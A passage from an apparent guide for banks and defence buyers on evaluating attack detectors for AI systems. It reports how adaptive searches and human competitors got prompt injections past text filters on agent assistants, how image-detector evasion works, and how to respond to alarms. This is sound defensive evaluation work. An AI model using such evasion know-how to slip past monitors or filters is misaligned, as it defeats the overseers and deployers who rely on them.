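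They tested the four filtering detectors on 80 cases from the AgentDojo tasks. The automated attacker had up to 800 attempts per case and received the detector's score and verdict after each one. The table shows results for assistants based on two 2025 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard one.

| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini | Fixed attack succeeds, Gemini | Adaptive attack succeeds, Gemini | Adaptive attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
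|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |

With Gemini, the adaptive attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard. A buyer who saw only the results for the fixed attack would have thought PIGuard was perfect. The 71% is based on 80 cases, so its margin of error is about ten points either way.

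PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74% to 39%, which fits the high false alarm rate that Liu found on the same kind of task. Nasr and colleagues didn't set the detectors to a common false alarm rate, and they doubt that PIGuard would still resist attacks at an acceptable one. Prompt Guard let the assistant work normally but made no difference to the attack on GPT-5 Mini. Changing the model from Gemini to GPT-5 Mini helped more against the attack than most of the detectors did.

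These figures may not apply to a bank, because the researchers left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, which plans the assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against them. This favours such designs, although they suit fewer tasks.

More than 500 people took part in the human test, a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text for an assistant to read and could watch its reasoning and tool calls as it responded, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Competitors and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. Among the people who attempted all 29, the best had a 75% success rate, and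 two others did worse than the search.

Most human attempts failed, however. With a defence called MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model. But even if only 1% of attempts succeed, 500 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of including at least one success. A test by three consultants in one afternoon could easily miss an attack that a large group of outsiders would find. The competitors could also see the assistant's reasoning, which someone forging an invoice could not.

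### Reporting the result

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%, because a useless detector can still have high accuracy. Testers should also report the attack success rate at several perturbation budgets, since a detector may stop small changes but miss slightly larger ones. Two 2026 papers by the same researchers show that reporting has improved but remains uneven.

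*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a second network that checks a classifier's answers and raises an alarm if it gives a low probability to the class the classifier chose. During training, the researchers repeatedly attacked both networks together and taught the checking network to recognise the results. They then attacked the finished detector in the same way. The table covers three sets of photographs and includes only attacks that fooled the classifier. The pixel limit allows each pixel to change by up to 8 levels out of 256, and the total limit caps the overall distance at 3.0. Each detection rate was measured at the false alarm rate stated in the table.

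| Photographs | Pixel limit: caught at 1% | Pixel limit: caught at 5% | Pixel limit: passed the detector | Total limit: caught at 1% | Total limit: passed the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22% | 39% | 57% | 1% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25% | 42% | 57% | 2% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 29% | 47% | 51% | 47% | 38% |

(The columns for attacks that passed use a separate threshold for each class, so they don't add up to 100% with the detection rates.)

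Four older detectors did much worse. When the researchers attacked each one directly under the pixel limit, 97–100% of the attacks got through. The new detector's advantage came almost entirely from training against adaptive attacks. Without that training, 99.8% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 got through.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute the results under the total limit to a weakness against a different type of change, but the size of the change may explain much of the pattern. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8 levels gives a total distance of about 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a limit of 3.0 allows a much bigger change. STL-10 photographs have 27,648 values at full size. If the researchers used them at that size, the pixel limit allows a total distance of up to 5.2 and the limit of 3.0 is stricter, which would explain why fewer attacks passed. Testing three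 or four limits of each type would have settled the question.

A detector that reads a classifier's internal features stops working when the owner replaces the classifier. The other paper, *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), adapts the old detector to the new classifier. The adapted detector had an average AUC of 0.877 against four attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch. The paper doesn't give a detection rate at a low false alarm rate. At the one threshold used, the detector labelled 71% of images correctly, but this figure doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms.

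The researchers checked that their attacks fooled the classifier, which got only 9% of the altered images right. But two details suggest that the attacks weren't good at evading the detector. The researchers gave the classifier and the detector equal weight in every attack instead of trying several values of $\lambda$. And the one-step attack lowered the AUC to 0.836, while an attack with 100 steps lowered it only to 0.912. The one-step images may have looked more normal partly because some of them failed to fool the classifier, but it is still a warning sign when a longer search does worse against the detector. A skilled attacker would probably lower the AUC below 0.877.

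### Why some claims are too good

A buyer can also check a detector's results against a mathematical proof. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that anyone with a robust detector could turn it into a robust classifier, though a very slow one, for changes half as large as those the detector handles.

Suppose the protected recogniser is robust for a picture of a launcher at a distance of 8. It labels the original picture "launcher", and it either labels every picture within a distance of 8 "launcher" or rejects it as suspect. The new classifier has to give the right answer for any picture that an attacker has moved by up to 4. It works as follows:

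1. Run the protected recogniser on the altered picture. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search all pictures within a distance of 4 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that picture.

The search always finds something, because the original is within 4 of the altered picture and the recogniser accepts it. Whatever it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, and the only label that the recogniser gives there is "launcher". So the new classifier is right. In symbols,

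$$R^{\,\epsilon/2}_{\text{classifier}} \le R^{\,\epsilon}_{\text{detector}}$$

where $R$ is the share of inputs on which an attacker can win within the stated distance. For the detector, $R$ also includes clean inputs that it rejects or labels wrongly. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

This classifier is too slow to run in practice because it has to search every nearby picture. Tramèr argues that the result still matters, because nobody knows how to use unlimited computing time to make classifiers more robust, and the evidence suggests that they lack training data. A detector that implies a slow classifier with record robustness should therefore surprise us as much as a fast classifier with record robustness would.

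Suppose a supplier reports results on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8 levels. The classifier gets 7% of clean pictures wrong, the detector wrongly flags 5%, and attacks succeed on 3%. These errors add up to at most 15%, so the claim implies a classifier that is right at least 85% of the time under changes of up to 4 levels. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The supplier may have made a breakthrough, but a weak test is more likely. The same calculation for the checking network in *Learning to Verify* implies a classifier that is right only about a third of the time, which is not implausible.

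Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study and a 2020 study led by Tramèr had already broken many of the 14. But the results for detectors with a mathematical guarantee matched the proof's prediction almost exactly, which suggests that the ordinary tests were flawed.

The proof also works in reverse. A classifier that resists changes of up to 4 yields a slow detector that resists changes of up to 8. Detectors can therefore resist changes at most about twice as large as robust classifiers can, and the prospects for robust classifiers are still modest. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training holds up in tests but scales poorly to large models and protects only against the type of change used in training. Randomised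 smoothing offers guarantees, but usually only for changes even smaller than those people fail to notice.

The proof doesn't directly cover detectors that use more than one input, such as query monitors or USAD. It also requires a distance that is the same in both directions. The difficulty of disguising a payment doesn't meet this condition, since a thief can easily make a purchase from a new phone look like one from a common phone but not like one from the cardholder's own.

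### How much should the attacker know?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole system and has ample computing power. They cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a stolen key overnight, but a supplier may need months to replace a detector whose method has leaked. Some detectors have a kind of key, such as the secret random value Blacklight uses in its fingerprints.

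Full access also makes up for testers' limited time. They may work for two weeks, while attackers can keep trying for years and share what they find.

HiddenLayer argues for a cloud detector on the grounds that attackers can't study what they can't obtain. The argument has some merit, because Skylight Cyber extracted Cylance's model from the product itself, which a cloud service would have prevented. But a criminal may be able to buy the service through a shell company and practise attacks using his own account. He can also learn from any visible reaction by the detector, as OARS does from rejected queries.

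The evidence suggests that keeping a detector's workings secret slows attackers down but doesn't stop them. MELON relies on a hidden instruction, and the automated search beat it 76% of the time on one model without any information about how MELON worked. With full information, the rate rose to 95%. Carlini and Wagner tested another of the ten detectors in their study against an attacker who had the classifier but not the detector. The attacker succeeded 84% of the time, or 98% with a change about 28% larger. Google doesn't publish how Model Armor works, yet 90% of attacks on the Gemini assistant got past it. In that test, however, the attacker could see the detector's score.

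The price of each attempt may protect a bank better than secrecy does. HopSkipJump needed at least 20,000 queries in Lee and colleagues' tests. At $4 for each declined payment, a card thief would spend $80,000 to disguise a $400 purchase. It would be unreasonable to reject a fraud monitor because it fails against an attacker with free, unlimited queries, unless the bank also runs a scoring service that offers them. Price gives less protection against malicious invoices, because the successful searches against the four text filters typically took 21 to 46 attempts with Gemini, and an attacker with his own copy of the detector can make them for almost nothing.

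Physical limits have a similar effect. A pattern that defeats a detector in edited images may fail once it is printed, dusty and 300 metres away. What an attacker knows about the model is also separate from what changes the attacker can make. For example, a test that gives the attacker every model weight but allows only small pixel changes would not have included tyres placed on a bomber, which required no knowledge of the model.

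*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) measures nine defences against black-box attackers of different strengths, because a defence that fails against a fully informed attacker may still help against a weaker one. A buyer can ask for the same range of results. If 5% of attacks succeed under realistic conditions and 95% succeed with full access, most of the protection depends on the attacker's ignorance or limited access, and the buyer can judge how long those limits will last. For a detector on a drone, they may last only until the first drone is shot down and searched.

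HiddenLayer could keep its detector secret from attackers and still have it tested by giving an outside laboratory full access under a confidentiality agreement. It could then publish both success rates, together with the false alarm rate at which the laboratory measured them.

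## Deciding whether to accept a tool and acting on its alarms

Few suppliers publish a test of that kind, so most buyers have to decide with less evidence. They can question the supplier, run their own trial, or both. They also need to decide who will act on the alarms before the first one arrives, because alarms only help if someone responds to them.

### Five questions for the supplier

| Question | An answer that would suffice | An answer that would not |
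|---|---|---|
| Which attacks did you test? | Named attacks for each class the buyer worries about, with the number of attempts and the result for each | "Protects against evasion, poisoning and theft" |
| Who ran the test? | A named tester with no stake in the sale, who chose the attacks and was free to report failures | The supplier's own researchers |
| At what false alarm rate? | Both rates from the same run and the same threshold, with the four counts behind them | "Low false positives", or an AUC alone |
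| What did the attacker know? | Attack success rates under realistic access and under full access, by testers who adapted their attacks to the detector | The result of one standard attack program |
| On whose data? | The buyer's own inputs, or inputs of the same kind that the supplier has never seen | A public benchmark |

Before asking for the supplier's false alarm rate, the buyer should work out the highest rate its analysts can handle. The bank with 13.7 million payments a day and two analysts can check 192 alarms a day, which is 0.0014% of its payments. If the supplier reports no false alarms on 10,000 legitimate payments, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 4,100 alarms a day.

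A supplier has good reason not to publish a list of the attacks that got past its tool, but it can show the list to a serious buyer under a confidentiality agreement. Refusing to do so should count against the supplier.

Most suppliers can't answer the last question because they have never seen the buyer's data. The buyer can find out by running the detector for a month in a mode that records alarms but blocks nothing, and replaying the reserved attacks during that time. The buyer should write down the pass mark before the trial, because people tend to accept a disappointing result once they have spent the money.

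The pass mark depends on how much money the detector saves. With the invented costs used earlier, where a missed attack costs $400, the best threshold lowered the bank's daily cost from about $5,500 to $3,100. That saves roughly $875,000 a year, so a $1 million licence would lose money. If a missed attack costs $40,000, the best threshold saves about $155 million a year, and almost any licence would be worth buying. The detector also has to beat free alternatives, such as the five search patterns that did as well as most detectors on contracts.

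### What HiddenLayer's public record answers

HiddenLayer publicises both its government work and its funding from investors. In October 2023 it announced a $1.25 million research contract from AFWERX, the US Air Force's innovation arm, to apply its platform to Air Force problems (HiddenLayer, 2023). This was its second contract under a scheme for small businesses. The announcement came at the start of the work and contains no results. A summary of what the detector caught and missed in those Air Force scenarios would be among the best evidence the company could offer.

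In December 2025 the company won a place on SHIELD, a contract through which the US Missile Defense Agency buys technology for the planned Golden Dome missile shield. HiddenLayer (2025) puts the contract's ceiling at $151 billion and credits the selection to the company's past performance on government work. That ceiling covers all the companies on the contract together. The Missile Defense Agency's *Notice of Awards* (2026) lists 2,440 awards, made in three rounds of 1,014, 1,086 and 340. The agency had received 2,463 proposals, according to Washington Technology's *MDA awards 1,014 companies slots on $151B Golden Dome contract vehicle* (2025), so about 99% of them succeeded. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Rejected Few Golden Dome Bidders in Making 2,400 Awards* (2026) counts 2,374 separate parent companies. Each company on the contract still has to compete for orders, according to the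 agency's notice in OrangeSlices AI's *MDA awards second in a series of awards for $151B SHIELD IDIQ* (2025).

The Pentagon's AI office runs a marketplace called Tradewinds, where government buyers can watch suppliers' pitch videos and award contracts more quickly. HiddenLayer (2026) announced in June that it had reached "Awardable" status there. Assessors score entries against set criteria, but HiddenLayer doesn't mention anyone attacking the product to test it.

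HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026, bringing its total to about $156 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). In its own release, HiddenLayer (2026) reports that recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in a year and that more than 50 new customers signed up, including banks and US defence and intelligence bodies. Although this is good evidence of demand, it is weak evidence of detection, because customers notice false alarms and outages but can't see the attacks a detector misses. The company also reports 39 patents, but patent examiners check that an invention is new without measuring how many attacks it catches. The investors include Morgan Stanley and the venture arms of Microsoft and the defence contractor Booz Allen, so a test by any of those firms would not be independent.

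This record leaves most of the five questions unanswered. It includes the company's own demonstrations, but no detection rate, outside test or result against an adaptive attacker. HiddenLayer may have such figures and share them privately, so a buyer should ask.

One useful change in the SHIELD announcement is that HiddenLayer now offers a version of its detector that runs entirely on the customer's own disconnected computers. This version needs no network link and keeps sensitive data in the building. But it also weakens the company's older argument that attackers can't study a detector in the cloud, since an enemy who captures or steals the local version can study it for as long as they like.

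### What the rules require in US defence

The main policy is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026). It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to test the AI they adopt and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It includes adversarial attacks among the events that AI incident response must handle. It doesn't set a detection rate or require anyone to buy a detector.

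The memorandum left the detail to two documents due within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. One is guidance setting baseline AI security practices, and the other is a set of standard methods for testing and verifying AI systems. The government does not appear to have published either by early November. Officials may still have met the deadline, because the memorandum required them only to submit the documents for review by then. It calls for publishing the test methods "where appropriate", so some may stay classified.

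For now, a defence buyer has to write its own test requirements into the contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* expects both documents to affect what agencies buy, so the contract should require the supplier to retest once the official methods appear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and calls for independent evaluation and a dedicated test range. The memorandum provides for a test range if Congress funds it.

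The memorandum says that no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This may apply to detectors, because a supplier comes close to having that ability if it can remotely update a detector that can block a model's answers. The unit should be able to override the detector and should approve every update.

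HiddenLayer's reading of the memorandum is more favourable to its own business. Bluhm (2026), in *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement*, argues that the memorandum calls for independent verification by tools that don't depend on any one model's supplier. The memorandum requires verification but doesn't say it must be independent. Bluhm suggests that buyers ask whether they can verify a model's integrity, whether they understand how it behaves under attack, and whether the security tools work on disconnected networks. These are reasonable questions, but a supplier could satisfy all three without having measured a detection rate.

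NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) does not give buyers the missing baseline, because its practices are voluntary and meant mainly for developers of AI agents. The practices also don't treat prompt injection or a planted backdoor as the cause of the incidents they cover.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a policy for securing its AI systems (section 1512) and a security framework for contractors that develop AI for it (section 1513). Because officials write the rules under both sections, a supplier has to follow whatever version is written into its contract.

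### What the rules require in finance

US bank supervisors treat a fraud model, and arguably a detector that protects it, as a source of model risk. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency established this approach in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. Under the guidance, banks should subject models to "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who are independent enough to object. They should also check a model's logic, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. A bank has to do this for models it buys as well as those it builds, and it needs a plan in case a supplier stops supporting a model.

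SR 11-7 predates most of the attacks that detectors are built to catch and doesn't mention adversarial examples, but its standards still suit detectors well. If a supplier won't reveal its methods or test results, effective challenge is difficult and the bank has to rely more on its own trials. Supervisors revise this kind of guidance, so a bank should check which version is in force and whether it covers language models.

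The US Treasury published a report on AI-specific cybersecurity risks in finance in March 2024. It lists poisoning, evasion and model extraction among the threats but imposes no requirements.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. It sets no minimum detection rate.

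The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not cover most of the systems that banks and armed forces would want to protect this way. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as the drone's vehicle recogniser. It lists the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so a model that decides on personal loans is covered, but it exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, such as the card-fraud model. The high-risk list also leaves out face checks that only confirm a customer's claimed identity.

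Lenders have extra time to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### How much an alarm justifies

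An alarm is usually wrong when attacks are rare, so the response should depend on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is real, $L$ the loss that acting would prevent, and $C$ the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when $pL$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

At the threshold that caught half the attacks in the earlier example, the bank had about 7 real alarms and 69 false ones a day, so $p$ is about 9%. Suppose a successful attack costs $400. Declining a legitimate payment costs $5, so declining makes sense whenever $p$ is above 1.2%. Asking the cardholder to confirm by text message might cost 50 cents, which lowers the limit to about 0.1%. Closing an honest customer's account might cost $200 in lost business, which raises the limit to 33%. In response to a single alarm at this threshold, the bank should therefore stop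 the payment but leave the account open.

Software can take minor, reversible steps on its own. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks can outpace human responders, so software may have to take these steps without waiting for a person. People should decide on steps that are disruptive or hard to undo. Automatic responses should also be mild because an attacker may set off alarms on purpose, for example to get a competitor's customers blocked.

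### An alarm in a payments team

Suppose the bank's monitor flags nine cards used on the same device. Someone has tried to make one payment with each card at the same shop, the first for $400, the second for $380, the third for $360 and so on. The software immediately holds the nine payments and alerts an analyst.

The analyst first checks for innocent explanations. A software update may have changed the data, the shop may be holding a sale, or the device may be a till. If none fits, the analyst searches for approved payments with the same pattern, because the attacker may have succeeded before the alarm was raised. Suppose the search finds that about 50 frauds a day have been getting through as small grocery payments from new devices. If the disguised purchases in each fraud total $400, the loss is $20,000 a day.

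The fraud manager now has to decide whether to keep using the model. Two analysts can handle only 192 cases a day, so people can't replace it. Fixed rules can, but they make more mistakes. If they wrongly decline one extra payment in every 1,000, using them for all payments would add 13,700 wrong declines a day and cost $68,500, more than three times the loss from the attack. Using them only for grocery payments from new devices, say 20,000 a day, would add 20 wrong declines and cost $100, so the narrow fallback is clearly better.

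Withdrawing the whole model makes sense when nobody can say which of its decisions are affected. A model file that no longer matches its trusted copy is the clearest case, and a suspected backdoor is another. The bank should name in advance the person who can order this, and a deputy for nights and weekends, because a committee that first meets after the alarm will take too long. It should also keep an older model or set of rules ready to run.

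The first step is different for an invoice assistant. Shutting down the computer it runs on may not be enough, because the assistant can reach other tools and services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes proposals from the same workshop to revoke an agent's credentials and limit containment to what the agent is authorised to do. The bank would cancel the assistant's access to payments and email, check every payment it has drafted since it read the suspect invoice, and have clerks prepare new payments by hand.

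### An alarm in a deployed unit

A drone's colour camera might show a lorry while its thermal camera suggests a launcher. If the detector raises an alarm when jamming has cut the link to base, the drone follows the rule its commander set before take-off. That rule might be to circle once and, if the cameras still disagree, treat the vehicle as unidentified and leave any decision to attack to a person.

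This caution causes delays in which a launcher may fire or drive away, whereas a customer can retry a declined payment a minute later. The enemy can also exploit the rule by laying conspicuous patterns on worthless objects, so that the drone wastes fuel circling them. Capping the number of extra looks per flight limits this waste, but the drone may then reach the cap before it finds the launcher.

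A small unit can fall back on people, but this reduces what it can do. If it flies six drones and has two people who can each watch one video feed, withdrawing the recogniser leaves four feeds unwatched. A commander might instead stop relying on the recogniser for the affected type of vehicle but keep using it to find roads, buildings and everything else.

The unit may never find out whether the vehicle was a launcher, so it should report suspected disguises to other units quickly, without waiting for proof. If two units report the same pattern, each has stronger evidence than its own report provides. If the enemy captures a drone, every unit with the same recogniser and detector should assume that the enemy can now test disguises against both.

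### Repairing and restoring the model

Restoring a clean backup is the usual repair in ordinary computer security, but for AI models it works for only one of the main causes of an alarm.

| Cause | Does restoring a trusted copy help? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model tampering after delivery | Yes | Restore the copy and find out how the attacker reached the file |
| Evasion | No: the copy has the same weakness | Retrain on the new attack, or rely less on fields the attacker controls |
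| Poisoned data | Only if the copy predates the poison | Remove the data and retrain |
| Backdoor from the supplier | No: the trusted copy contains it | Change supplier, or retrain and test again |
| Prompt injection | No: the model is intact | Remove the document, reverse its effects and tighten the assistant's permissions |

Before returning a repaired model to full use, the team should replay the attack that caused the incident, the older attacks it reserved for testing, and a sample of ordinary traffic. A bank can then send 5% of payments to the repaired model for a few days and compare its decisions with those of the fallback. A military unit can't split its targets this way, but it can test the model by flying over its own disguised vehicles first.

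Official advice on this is still incomplete. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of NIST's general incident guidance as future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. In the meantime, banks and armed forces have to write their own procedures and should rehearse them.

### What evidence to keep

An investigator may not be able to reproduce an attack afterwards, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time and a monitored model may have changed since. The records have to be made at the time. For each alarm, the team should keep:

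- the original input, such as the PDF or the camera frame, as well as the numbers that the software extracted from it;
- the model's answer and scores, and for an assistant, everything in its context and every tool call;
- the hash of the model file, and the detector's version, settings, threshold and score;
- related inputs from before and after, including those that raised no alarm;
- who decided what, when, and on what grounds.

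Keeping the original input matters most when the detector's supplier receives only a feature vector, because the supplier can't provide the input later. The team should also keep records of false alarms, since it needs them to measure the false alarm rate. A drone should encrypt its records, because otherwise an enemy who recovers the wreck learns which disguises the detector noticed.

How long to keep these records depends on how long it takes to find out what happened. A log deleted after seven days is useless for tracing a fraud that the cardholder disputes a month later. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

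Some of the evidence may be on the supplier's computers. According to ExecutiveGov, the workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities. A buyer can ask the supplier to report any breach of the supplier's systems, or any newly discovered way to evade the detector, within a fixed time such as 24 hours. The contract should also let the buyer obtain its raw logs on request and keep them if it changes supplier.
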